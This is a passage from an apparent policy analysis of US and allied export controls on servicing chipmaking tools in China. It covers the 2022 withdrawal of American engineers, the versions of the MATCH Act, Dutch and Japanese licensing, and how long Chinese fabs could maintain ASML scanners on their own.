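The withdrawal is evidence only about the loss of American help, because most other help continued. According to McGuire, companies from allied countries have kept staff at advanced Chinese fabs, including those of SMIC and Huawei. ASML's 2022 instruction applied to its employees in the United States, not to its engineers in China, who are mostly Chinese.

American companies are strong in deposition and etching, where fabs already do much of the maintenance themselves. The Chinese fabs' continued operation is therefore fairly good evidence that a fab can run for a while without American etching engineers, but it is almost no evidence about losing ASML's support. It is more surprising that they managed without KLA, which has few rivals in inspection. They may have relied on stored parts, Japanese tools or KLA machines that needed little attention.

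Allied companies also gained business. McGuire cites a congressional finding that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese companies that American firms could not sell to, while their total revenue from China grew by only 50%. This revenue came mostly from selling tools, but a fab that replaces an unsupported American etching tool with a new Japanese one also gets Japanese engineers to service it.

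Stockpiles also helped the fabs, though nobody outside them knows how much. CSIS reported that in July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, said Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" all the tools and spare parts they had bought. A Lam executive described similar stockpiling a month later. Fabs can also take parts from uninstalled tools for use in the ones that are running.

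YMTC had prepared for longer than most. CSIS says the company began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, when it faced no significant US export controls. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time. A fab with no warning would probably have fared worse in 2022.

Chinese toolmakers have since taken over more of the work. *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026) reports that YMTC plans to buy as much as 70% of the equipment for its fourth fab from Chinese suppliers, a much larger share than in its existing fabs. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) notes that advanced NAND still depends on foreign equipment. The remaining 30% could include the tools that are hardest to replace, so the share of Chinese tools is a poor guide to whether the fab could run on them alone.

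Replacement has been slow at times. SMIC delayed a new fab in Beijing after the 2022 rules, and Tom's Hardware's *China's Largest Chipmaker Delays New Fab, Sanctions Likely Root Cause* suggested that late deliveries of Chinese tools might have caused the delay.

The ban had other gaps besides the sales from Asian factories. Chinese companies could buy American tools for fabs that the United States had not listed. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, more than half of it from American companies. An engineer who installs a tool at an unlisted fab can legally teach its staff to maintain it, and the staff could then use that knowledge at an advanced fab across the street.

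The 2022 rule cut off service and new tools at the same time, so their effects are also impossible to separate. YMTC's lower layer count, for example, is better explained by unfamiliar Chinese tools than by badly maintained American ones. A clean test would compare two similar fabs with the same access to new equipment, only one of which had lost its vendor engineers.

### Foreign-owned fabs in China

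Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan also have advanced fabs in China. Section 744.23 initially applied to them as it did to Chinese companies, because it was based on the fab's location. The bureau said it would judge their licence applications case by case, on factors such as the level of technology and the customers.

The United States also quickly let Samsung and SK Hynix supply their Chinese fabs for a year without separate licences, Jeong reported. They needed this exemption because a toolmaker that fears breaking an unfamiliar rule may stop helping a customer the government never meant to hurt, as KLA planned to do with SK Hynix.

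The grace period later became a standing permission to receive American tools and parts. The United States withdrew that permission in 2025 and moved the companies to annual licences. The government can now refuse or add conditions each year, which makes it harder for a fab to plan years ahead.

Foreign-owned fabs in China have less trouble getting engineers than parts. Section 744.6 currently restricts servicing only at fabs whose owners are headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. An American can therefore repair a Japanese tool at a Samsung fab in China without a licence under that section, but the fab still needs US permission for American equipment.

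This has affected SK Hynix's NAND plant in Dalian most. The company wanted to expand it, but US officials held up approval for the American equipment, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). SK Hynix had some leverage. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, was planning to spend about $45 billion on two fabs in Marcy, New York, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026), and SK Hynix argued that more production in Dalian would help pay for them.

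The bargaining failed, at least for now. *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* that relays Reuters, says Solidigm gave up its option to lease the land in Marcy in early December 2026. A spokesperson for New York's governor blamed the US administration for not clearing the way. The licences may not have been the only reason, since 권 notes that SK Hynix had also suspended plans to raise outside investment for Solidigm. Solidigm says it is still looking at sites around the world.

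The Dalian dispute is about equipment for expansion, and none of these reports suggests that the plant's existing tools have gone without parts or repairs. But a company that needs US government approval for both new equipment and maintenance has to consider that a dispute over one could affect the other.

Samsung and SK Hynix seem to be preparing for worse access to Western tools. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both are spending more on upgrading their NAND lines in China through 2027, even though future supplies of these tools have become less predictable. They may simply want to meet strong demand for memory, but Chinese fabs also bought early when they faced the threat of American controls. Each new foreign tool makes the Samsung and SK Hynix fabs more productive now, but adds to the equipment they would have to maintain if the licences stop.

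## Dutch and Japanese licensing, and the US bill to override it

The Dutch and Japanese governments decide whether ASML and Tokyo Electron can work in advanced Chinese fabs, and both have let the companies continue. The American servicing ban doesn't stop this work. A bill before the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would give allies a few months to adopt American limits. If they refused, the United States would apply its own law to their companies.

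### What the Netherlands and Japan allow

The Netherlands has required export licences for some immersion DUV scanners since 2023 and extended its rules in 2024 and 2025. Japan has its own controls on advanced tools. Both countries are closer to the American position on selling new equipment than on servicing existing equipment. According to ChinaTalk, they let their companies service tools in Chinese fabs, even tools the companies can no longer sell there. ASML can therefore maintain advanced scanners in fabs known to make advanced chips, and Tokyo Electron can maintain advanced deposition and etching tools.

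This arrangement favours fabs that bought early. A scanner that reached China before a licence rule took effect can keep receiving ASML's help for the rest of its working life, and the rule limits only how many more scanners the fab can add.

In 2024 the United States asked its allies to restrict servicing too. Alan Estevez, then the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, distinguished routine servicing from work on key components, which Washington was more concerned about stopping. The distinction makes technical sense because a fab's own staff can change filters or clean a chamber, but nobody in China can make a replacement for a Zeiss lens. A limit on key components would have let allied companies keep much of their everyday business and still eventually idled some machines. It would also have required several governments to agree on which of many thousands of parts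 were key.

Press reports in August 2024 suggested that the Dutch government would let some of ASML's licences for service in China lapse. If the reports were right, at least part of that work already needed Dutch permission. In 2026, ChinaTalk was still describing ASML staff stationed at Chinese fabs, so no general withdrawal had followed. The government could have refused licences for particular parts or customers, but outsiders would have trouble telling because the Dutch cabinet does not publicly discuss its dealings with individual companies.

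### The fabs that the bill would cover

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington State, introduced the House bill, H.R. 8170, on 2 April 2026 (US House of Representatives, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, 2026). Eleven days later, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced S. 4281 (US Senate, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, 2026). Baumgartner then proposed replacing his bill with a milder one (US House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026).

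All three texts place their strictest limits on "covered facilities", although the substitute calls them "key semiconductor manufacturing facilities". They differ on which factories count:

| Facility in China | First House bill | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned fab making advanced chips | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| SMIC, CXMT or YMTC fab making only older chips | Covered | Covered | Unclear |
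| Huawei or Hua Hong fab making only older chips | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Chinese toolmaker's factory | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Foreign company's new fab for advanced chips | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Foreign company's existing fab | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The first House bill and the Senate bill define covered facilities largely by who owns them, so officials would not have to prove what a particular building makes, a requirement that has weakened the American ban. SMIC's two buildings joined by a bridge would both be covered because SMIC owns them. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* notes that a subsidiary or joint venture created under a new name would also fall under the rules automatically.

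The first House bill went furthest, covering any facility that Huawei and the other listed companies had ever owned and any that manufactured at their direction. Both early texts also covered companies with a joint venture or joint research agreement with a listed company. Read literally, this could include a foreign chipmaker whose only tie to a listed Chinese company was such an agreement.

The substitute drops the partners and no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, a Chinese contract chipmaker. Their fabs would still count, but only if someone established that they made advanced chips. For SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, the substitute refers to facilities of any such company "that is restricted" by existing US controls. If the phrase describes the company, all its fabs are covered, but if it describes the facility, SMIC's bridge is a problem again. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled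 Back Under Pressure* (2026) uses the narrower reading, that the limits apply to facilities already barred from using American tools.

Samsung and SK Hynix would keep their exemption only for fabs that exist when the bill becomes law, and only while a company based outside China owns and operates them. None of the texts makes clear whether a large extension to an existing fab would count as the same facility.

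Every version of the bill covers Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC. The aim is to deny them the foreign components they need to build replacements for foreign machines.

### From refusing service to licensing it

All three texts define servicing the same way. The definition covers any servicing, "whether in-person or remote", and its examples include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, troubleshooting and advice on maintenance. An ASML engineer in Veldhoven who read a machine's data and told a technician in Shanghai which valve to change would be servicing the machine. An instructor who taught the technician how to change it probably would be too.

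The bill would control this work in two ways. At a covered facility, the licence requirement applies to nearly every foreign tool, however old. Elsewhere in China, it applies to specified equipment that Chinese companies cannot yet match, which the substitute calls "chokepoint" equipment. That includes immersion DUV scanners. Under the substitute, the two requirements would work roughly as follows:

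| Tool that needs service | At a covered facility | At another Chinese-owned fab | At an existing foreign-owned fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV scanner | Licence | Licence | Probably no licence |
| Older etching tool, not on the chokepoint list | Licence | No licence | No licence |

ASML would therefore need permission to service immersion scanners anywhere in China, even in fabs that make nothing more advanced than car chips. Tokyo Electron would need permission across China only for its listed tools.

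The three texts differ most on how officials should treat licence applications. The first House bill and the Senate bill require a policy of denial for servicing, which would make the licence requirement a ban in practice. The substitute keeps the requirement but drops the policy of denial, so officials could approve or refuse each application on its merits. Reuters reported the change on 16 April, after the first version had alarmed toolmakers in the United States and abroad.

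The House Foreign Affairs Committee further amended the substitute and approved it 36 to 8 on 22 April, according to *MATCH Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. The softer approach to servicing seems to have lasted. In early December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), a summary that draws on Bloomberg, reported that negotiators had rejected an outright ban and settled on requiring US permission for companies such as ASML to service restricted tools.

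The compromise may be less generous than it sounds, because repairs often need parts, which the substitute controls separately. Sending almost any item to a covered facility would require a licence that officials would normally refuse. An ASML engineer might get permission to repair a scanner but not to bring a replacement module. Unless officials approved the part and the visit together, a servicing licence would mostly help with calibration, diagnosis and repairs using parts the fab already had.

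Software updates raise a similar problem because they are listed as an example of servicing, but software is also an "item" under American export rules. The same update could need a licence with no stated licensing policy under one clause and face a presumption of denial under another. The Commerce Department would have to settle this when it wrote the regulations.

One clause of the substitute could restore a stricter policy on servicing by engineers. It requires officials to certify each year that applications to export items face a presumption of denial, and that applications for servicing "are reviewed under the same standard". This could mean that servicing applications face the same presumption as exports. It more likely means that the United States and its allies must judge servicing applications alike, since the drafters left the presumption out of every other passage on servicing.

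The time taken to approve licences would matter as well as the approval rate. If ASML needed a new licence for each fault and waited three weeks for it, the machine could stand idle for those three weeks. A licence that covered a year of ordinary maintenance at a named fab would do much less harm. The substitute sets no time limit for a decision and doesn't specify how much work one licence could cover.

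ChinaTalk found the bill too vague to determine whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep supplying lasers for immersion scanners to a fab that ASML could no longer serve. The substitute is more specific, directing officials to consider deep ultraviolet light sources, lasers and optics when they list chokepoint equipment, along with electrostatic chucks and certain radio-frequency generators for other tools. A listed laser would be hard to send to any Chinese-owned fab. An unlisted laser under US jurisdiction could still face a presumption of denial if it were bound for a covered facility.

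### How long allies would have

Once the bill became law, American officials would begin negotiating with "allied supplier countries" and draw up lists of the equipment and facilities to control. If a country did not adopt matching controls by the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to its exports. The House and Senate texts set different timetables:

| Term | First House bill | Senate bill | House substitute | December version, as reported |
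|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on servicing licences | Denial | Denial | None stated | US permission, no outright ban |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | Not reported |
| Expiry | After 5 years | None | After 5 years | Not reported |

The version Faisal describes thus combines the shorter deadline with the softer servicing rule. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 30 May 2027. Under the substitute's timetable, they would have until 28 August, or 27 October with the extension.

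Officials could grant the extension only once. To do so, they would have to certify that the ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls, and explain what they were doing to stop Chinese buyers from stockpiling in the meantime. A public deadline gives buyers more reason to stockpile, and spare parts are easier to store than scanners.

The bill defines an allied supplier country as any country outside the group of adversaries that makes chokepoint equipment, which can include components. It doesn't name the Netherlands or Japan. If officials listed the optics of immersion scanners, Germany could qualify because Zeiss makes them. Both House texts require officials to certify that all such countries have adopted the controls, so each added country would make full agreement less likely.

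The Senate bill would treat each country separately and limit its servicing rule to tools from a country that has refused to cooperate. If officials could not certify every country, the House substitute would require a licence for servicing foreign tools at covered facilities, without limiting this to tools from the countries that had refused. Read literally, it could require Tokyo Electron to get American permission because the Netherlands had refused to cooperate, even if Japan had adopted every control.

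The Senate text also emphasizes persuasion more. It describes an agreement with allies, reached partly through "positive incentives", as the best and most sustainable approach. Before imposing controls, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would seriously harm national security. ChinaTalk says the House and Senate bills are identical in substance, but this description fits the first House text much better than the substitute. ChinaTalk also describes the controls as close to permanent, but both House texts would expire after five years.

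### American law as the fallback

The United States would reach a reluctant ally's companies mainly through the foreign direct product rule, which currently exempts exports from the Netherlands and Japan. The substitute lists removing such exemptions as one step the Commerce Department could take.

The bill could cover a very broad range of goods, including foreign products with any controlled American content and foreign products containing a chip presumed to have been made with American software or equipment. A modern circuit board would almost certainly be covered. A simple metal bracket might fall outside the definition, but not if its maker had used controlled American technology to produce it.

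The Commerce Department could also use its existing control over components. ASML relies on Cymer in San Diego for light sources, so the department could let Cymer supply them only on condition that the finished scanners never went to a covered facility. This might be easier to enforce than a claim over a scanner assembled in the Netherlands, because the light source ships from the United States. It would give the department less control over repairs to a scanner already in China if those repairs needed no new American parts.

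For repairs, the House substitute refers to General Prohibition 10, an existing rule that forbids people to service an item subject to US export regulations if they know that someone has broken, or is about to break, the regulations in connection with it. A toolmaker that knew a machine had reached a Chinese fab illegally could therefore break American law by repairing it. The bill would have the department clarify how the rule applies to covered facilities. On its own, the rule would do little to stop service on a scanner that ASML had sold to China legally.

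The department would also write to the heads of foreign toolmakers when it imposed the controls, setting out their obligations and the penalties. The letters would make it hard for a company to claim it didn't know the rules. According to ChinaTalk, the United States could in theory fine ASML or Tokyo Electron, seize assets or cut the companies off from American technology. Cutting ASML off would also hurt American and Taiwanese chipmakers, who depend on its machines, so fines or pressure on individual shipments seem more likely.

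An ally that later adopted matching controls could get the American ones lifted. The substitute would require the department to restore them within 60 days if officials found that the ally had materially weakened its controls, "including through licensing administration policies or practices". The American controls could therefore return if the Netherlands granted too many licences, even if its law stayed the same, so American officials would in effect be reviewing Dutch licensing decisions.

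### The argument about equal treatment

The bill's sponsors want to slow China's advanced chipmaking and to stop allied companies from taking business that American companies must refuse. Senator Pete Ricketts, who introduced the Senate bill, stressed the second aim in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. He said American restrictions are stronger than those of close allies and "This status quo puts American companies last." He also complained that Beijing uses front companies to get around controls on named firms.

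The complaint about competition is well founded, since ASML and Tokyo Electron greatly increased their sales to Chinese companies that American firms could not supply. Chris McGuire, who drew Congress's attention to those sales, supports the bill. In *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, published by Representative Goodlander's office, he points out that chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China, Japan's second largest, and America's third largest. These rankings help explain why the bill would hurt the Netherlands more than the United States. They also show that American toolmakers still have a large business in China to lose.

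American toolmakers have argued that this competition is unfair, but according to Reuters they also disliked the first House bill because it would have added new countrywide and company-wide restrictions to those they already face. Lam Research, for example, would have lost the right to sell its cryogenic etching tools anywhere in China. Lam presumably wants Tokyo Electron to lose customers but doesn't want to lose its own. The substitute bill dropped the countrywide limit on those tools.

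The substitute also includes protections for American companies. It doesn't direct officials to impose controls that allies fail to match, and it forbids them to use the extension in ways that would harm American companies' lead over allied ones. Without these terms, American toolmakers could face new restrictions during a long negotiation while their rivals kept selling.

Equal treatment alone doesn't determine how strict the rules should be, because the United States could also achieve it by letting Lam, Applied Materials and KLA return to advanced Chinese fabs. The bill's sponsors don't want that, so their case depends on whether withdrawing service would hold back Chinese chipmaking enough to justify the harm to allies. ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion, saying that anyone who considers the largest possible lead over China critical to security should obviously support the bill.

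IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), citing the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, reports that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. This appears to be close to ASML's entire business in China. The company had sales of about €29.8 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. If the fourth quarter matched the third, the year's total would be about €41.5 billion, and China's share of roughly one-fifth would be about €8.3 billion. Under the bill, ASML could still supply older machines to many fabs and serve foreign-owned ones, so the actual loss would probably be well below the maximum, especially if officials approved most servicing licences.

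ASML earned 25% of its income from service and upgrades worldwide in 2025, so its share from service in China must have been smaller. ChinaTalk, however, suggests that servicing tools in China brings in as much as 25% of an allied company's income.

### The argument about sovereignty

The Dutch cabinet's main objection is that the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies export. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports that the cabinet told Politico the bill's reach over ASML was unacceptable between partners. The government also cited the economic risk, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Trade minister Sjoerdsma and prime minister Rob Jetten promised to do everything they could to get the proposal scrapped, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

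The European Commission objects to the method too. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, and that one ally should not impose them on the rest. Both this position and the Dutch one leave room for a negotiated limit on servicing, and neither is a defence of unlimited service for advanced Chinese fabs.

Supporters of the bill reply that the United States has already tried consultation. American officials have been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese since the Biden administration, and the bill would add several more months of talks before the United States acted alone. This is a fair answer to the charge that the bill ignores diplomacy, but it is less convincing on sovereignty, because the Dutch and Japanese would have little to negotiate about if the United States would impose the same result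 after the deadline anyway.

ChinaTalk adds that the Netherlands and Japan have implicitly accepted American jurisdiction in some cases, by letting the United States use it to stop banned tools from being smuggled through other countries. This is a much smaller concession than the MATCH Act would require, because American action against smuggling helps the Dutch government enforce its own policy, while the Act could forbid work that the Dutch government had expressly licensed.

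A similar dispute arose in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop construction of a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe by ordering American companies and their European subsidiaries to halt work. European governments told the companies to carry on, and the administration lifted the sanctions within months. According to ChinaTalk, the MATCH Act is unlikely to cause as serious a breach, because Europe wanted the pipeline for energy security, while the present dispute mainly concerns the income of a few companies. ChinaTalk also notes that allies have recently tolerated worse from the United States, including threats to annex Greenland.

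Those differences make a complete breakdown unlikely. If The Hague nevertheless followed the example of 1982, ASML would have to disobey either the Dutch government or the US government, which has power over its light sources. It would probably obey Washington, because it could not build scanners for anyone without American components. The Dutch government therefore has more influence over the bill before it passes than it would have afterwards.

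### The argument about Chinese substitutes

Opponents can also argue that the bill would help Chinese toolmakers. A fab that can no longer count on ASML or Tokyo Electron has a strong reason to buy a Chinese machine, even a worse one, and to help the manufacturer improve it. Foreign toolmakers might never win that customer back, and the United States and its allies would lose whatever influence the service relationship gave them.

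ChinaTalk takes this objection more seriously for deposition and etching tools, which the substitute partly spares, than for lithography. It judges some Chinese deposition and etching tools to be at or near the level needed for advanced chips, although their makers would struggle to replace Tokyo Electron's large installed base quickly. China has no comparable replacement for ASML's immersion scanners, so the objection is weakest for the machines that remain the substitute's main target.

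Supporters can reply that Chinese fabs such as YMTC's have been replacing foreign tools for years. A rule that speeds this up slightly may still be worthwhile if it takes away working machines sooner. Chinese toolmakers would gain customers under the bill, but they would also lose suppliers because it would restrict the foreign components they need.

The Senate bill includes a test for whether Chinese competition has made a control pointless. Beyond a fixed minimum list, the bill would control a tool only if China did not make enough of an equally good one. "Enough" means that Chinese makers could supply 75% of the current demand from all the adversary countries combined. The tools would also have to be good enough in cost, speed, reliability and precision that an advanced chipmaker outside those countries would be content to use them.

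A Chinese tool could meet most of China's needs and still fail that demanding standard because Samsung or TSMC would prefer the foreign one. The Senate bill also compares tools as of the day it becomes law, so later progress might not count. The House substitute leaves "high volume" undefined, but it has officials review the list every year and sets no date for the comparison, which would make it easier to remove a tool from it once China had learned to make that tool well.

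ASML declined to comment on the bill to Reuters in April. Like the Dutch government, it has a clear financial interest in keeping its Chinese customers. The argument about substitutes may still be right, but it would apply to almost any restriction, including the EUV ban in effect since 2019, and China has still not replaced EUV in production.

### The bill in December 2026

Sponsors in both chambers have tried to attach the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Baumgartner proposed this in June 2026 (US House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). In July, the leaders of the Senate's defence bill planned to include the MATCH Act in it, along with two bills on AI chips (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Beijing denounced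 the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

Semafor reported that the White House opposed the three bills in August, when three conservative groups were pressing House Republican leaders to keep them in the final package. Its opposition matters for servicing even if the bill passes, because the administration would decide on the licences. ChinaTalk expected officials to enforce little more than the minimum. The first House bill would have left them almost no discretion over servicing in advanced Chinese fabs. Removing the policy of denial would give much of that discretion back to an administration that has been reluctant to tighten controls.

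On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the three bills to the defence package. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker who had to agree. Four days later, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) quoted Senator Jim Banks describing export-control legislation by Ricketts and others as "baked into that bill". Banks sponsors one of the AI chip bills and was urging his colleagues to pass the package, so he had reason to present the matter as settled.

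Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the MATCH Act too broad. He said that it needed changes and might slip to 2027 if Congress could not make them in time, IO+ reported on 8 December, citing Politico. Both reports could be right, because a measure that leaders have agreed to include can still be dropped before the final vote. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue for dropping it.

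The MATCH Act was not yet law in early December, and ASML and Tokyo Electron could still service advanced Chinese fabs under Dutch and Japanese rules. Congress aimed to pass the defence bill by the end of the year. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. If the MATCH Act has not passed by that date, either in the defence bill or separately, its sponsors will have to introduce it again, and both sides could reopen the compromise on servicing.

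## How long Chinese fabs could run without the toolmakers

If the MATCH Act passed and officials refused most servicing licences, advanced Chinese fabs would lose servicing from ASML and Tokyo Electron, as they lost it from the American toolmakers in 2022. The immersion DUV scanners would probably be the hardest machines to keep running. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined*, the ASML machines already in China make every advanced chip the country produces. Forecasts for the scanners range from a sharp decline within a year to almost no disruption.

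### How many machines China has

China had about 343 immersion DUV machines in early 2026, according to the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), which wants to ban all sales of such machines to China. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reported the estimate, and WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) breaks it down by model:

| Model | Estimated machines |
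|---|---|
| ASML NXT:1980i | 270 |
| ASML NXT:2050i | 22 |
| ASML NXT:2000i | 6 |
| Not identified | About 45 |

The counts for the three named models add up to 298, although WinFuture gives their total as 296. The unidentified machines could be older ASML models or Nikon scanners, so some of the 343 may not be ASML's. The estimate counts machines delivered since 2012, and it is unclear how many still run. Most probably do, since even much older ASML systems are usually still in use.

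CTS estimates that Chinese companies bought 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion. Nobody can confirm these figures from ASML's published accounts. AEI also estimated about 90 machines for 2024, by taking 70% of the 129 immersion systems ASML shipped worldwide. CTS may have used the same method, in which case their agreement is little extra evidence. If the figures are right, more than half of the fleet was at most about two years old at the start of 2026.

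The much larger figure of 1,400 ASML machines comes from Shen Bo, the company's president in China. In November 2023 he said that by the end of that year ASML "will have installed nearly 1,400 lithography and metrology machines in China", according to TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023). The total includes metrology machines, which only measure wafers, so the number of scanners was lower. Yicai Global's *ASML China to Focus on Maintenance, Service, President Says* describes the total the same way.

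Shen's figure is also out of date, because it leaves out the large purchases of 2024 and 2025. By CTS's numbers, at most 164 of the 343 immersion machines had reached China by the end of 2023, or 12% of Shen's total. Most of the rest of that total were simpler scanners or measuring tools. A service ban that covered only immersion machines would therefore leave ASML free to maintain most of what it has installed in China.

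### The rival forecasts

TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025) reports that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expected China's immersion lithography machines to degrade sharply within a year if the country lost routine ASML maintenance. CNAS cited sources for this forecast, but TrendForce does not name them or explain how much worse the machines would get.

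ChinaTalk mentions a stronger claim, that "some experts" expect all the tools to be inoperable within a year. This may be the CNAS forecast, exaggerated as it was repeated. The two claims are quite different, because a scanner whose overlay error has doubled has degraded sharply but can still print older chips.

CNAS and AEI both give a service interval of six months, so a machine cut off for a year would miss about two services. The one-year forecast may be based on this. But missing a service doesn't necessarily make a machine break down, and AEI doesn't predict when an unserviced machine would stop. It says only that a fleet could run indefinitely with continued servicing.

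ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, gave the opposite forecast in November 2026 at an event held by the news site Semafor, where he spoke alongside Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs. According to the Chinese news site Guancha's *光刻机巨头* (2026), Fouquet said that if ASML left its Chinese customers' fabs, someone would immediately start servicing its machines under another brand. ASML would no longer know the machines' condition or control them, but they would not necessarily stop running.

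Fouquet said this had already happened to some of ASML's peers, whose former customers' fabs were still running normally. In Guancha's account he did not name the peers, but the American toolmakers that left in 2022 fit the description. Their departure is weak evidence of how the fabs would run without ASML, because ASML and Tokyo Electron stayed in the fabs.

According to Guancha's headline, ASML's chief said the fabs could operate normally without the company's service, but his reported remarks don't go that far. 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026) gives a similar account and adds that other technicians would soon take over the repairs.

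Fouquet knows the machines and the Chinese market better than most people who predict a collapse. But he also has a strong reason to call a ban useless, since ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. The previous month, his finance chief, Roger Dassen, had said the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, citing Reuters).

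@lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, agrees in *Lithography War* that someone else would take over. The engineer suggests Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese toolmaker, which would be free to service and copy a fleet worth more than $25 billion. The engineer opposes the ban for that reason, but wants to limit China's advanced chipmaking by other means. This second opinion is useful because the engineer doesn't share the company's stated position on export controls, though the pseudonym makes the engineer's experience and interests hard to check.

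Both sides could be partly right. A Chinese company might take over servicing on the first day but do it so badly that the fleet declined sharply within a year. The outcome depends on the people, parts and replacement machines available to the company.

### Engineers who could change employer

ASML expected to have more than 1,600 employees in mainland China by the end of 2023, up from about 500 in early 2018, according to TMTPost. Many of them developed software or measuring tools, so the number of field service engineers was smaller. Shen said employees often took calls from customers at two or three in the morning and had to help at once. A fab would want to hire people with that experience.

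ChinaTalk expects these engineers to do the same work for a new employer at higher pay. The toolmakers' subcontractors in China would be Chinese companies, so they could stay too. Some engineers might hesitate to break confidentiality agreements with ASML, but a fab with state support could probably protect them. Former ASML engineers have reportedly already helped with China's EUV prototype.

Nearly four-fifths of the fleet is one model, the NXT:1980i, so an engineer who knows it could work at many fabs. That knowledge would stay useful for years because nobody would be adding new ASML models. Engineers from different fabs could also pool what they had learned if a Chinese service company or the government brought them together.

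Chinese fabs would still lose ASML's specialists, its diagnostic software and its knowledge of other customers' faults. According to @lithos_graphein, the scanners also generate data that the fabs running them cannot see. The engineer worries that a Chinese toolmaker would eventually get this data and use it to design its own scanners. Until then, the fabs presumably could not use the data for repairs either.

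Local engineers could therefore probably handle most familiar faults from the start and would get better at unfamiliar ones with practice. The fabs would have to accept some expensive accidents, like SMIC's during annual maintenance in 2025.

### Spare parts, new and used

ChinaTalk considers parts a greater problem than labour, but says nobody knows how a cutoff would turn out. A fab would first use its own stock of spare parts, which companies have had years to build up. ASML also had 12 warehousing and logistics centres and a repair centre in China in 2023. After a ban, the law might forbid ASML to release the parts held there, but China could seize them.

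Fabs also have whole machines in reserve. CXMT and YMTC have bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by 自由時報 in *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (2026). Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, told Congress that Chinese companies buy immersion machines to make older chips, then stockpile the machines or move them to more advanced production lines.

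An unused scanner contains a complete set of new parts, including the lens and stages that only ASML can supply. A fab could take it apart to keep its existing scanners running, but would lose the capacity the new one would have added. This would make sense for a fab that expected no more help from ASML, because it would struggle to install the new scanner without that help.

Once the unused machines ran out, fabs could strip broken ones for parts. With 270 machines of the same model, they could take the stage from a scanner with a failed laser to repair a second scanner, and the lens to repair a third. This would be less useful if many machines needed the same part, since that part would also be worn in the scanners being stripped. The scanners also belong to several companies, each of which would prefer to keep its own, so the government might have to decide which companies give up machines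 and which receive the parts.

Fabs can also buy parts from outside ASML's supply chain. ChinaTalk describes unauthorised vendors as rampant in the industry, and some sell copies made from leaked designs. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers have used reverse-engineered and grey-market parts to upgrade ASML scanners.

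The best evidence that Chinese fabs could maintain ASML's scanners themselves is that they reportedly upgraded the machines to improve overlay, which requires precise work on important subsystems and careful calibration afterwards. But they did this while ASML was still servicing machines in China, and the number of successful upgrades is unknown. A fab can also choose when to attempt an upgrade and which machine to risk, which it can't do when a machine breaks down.

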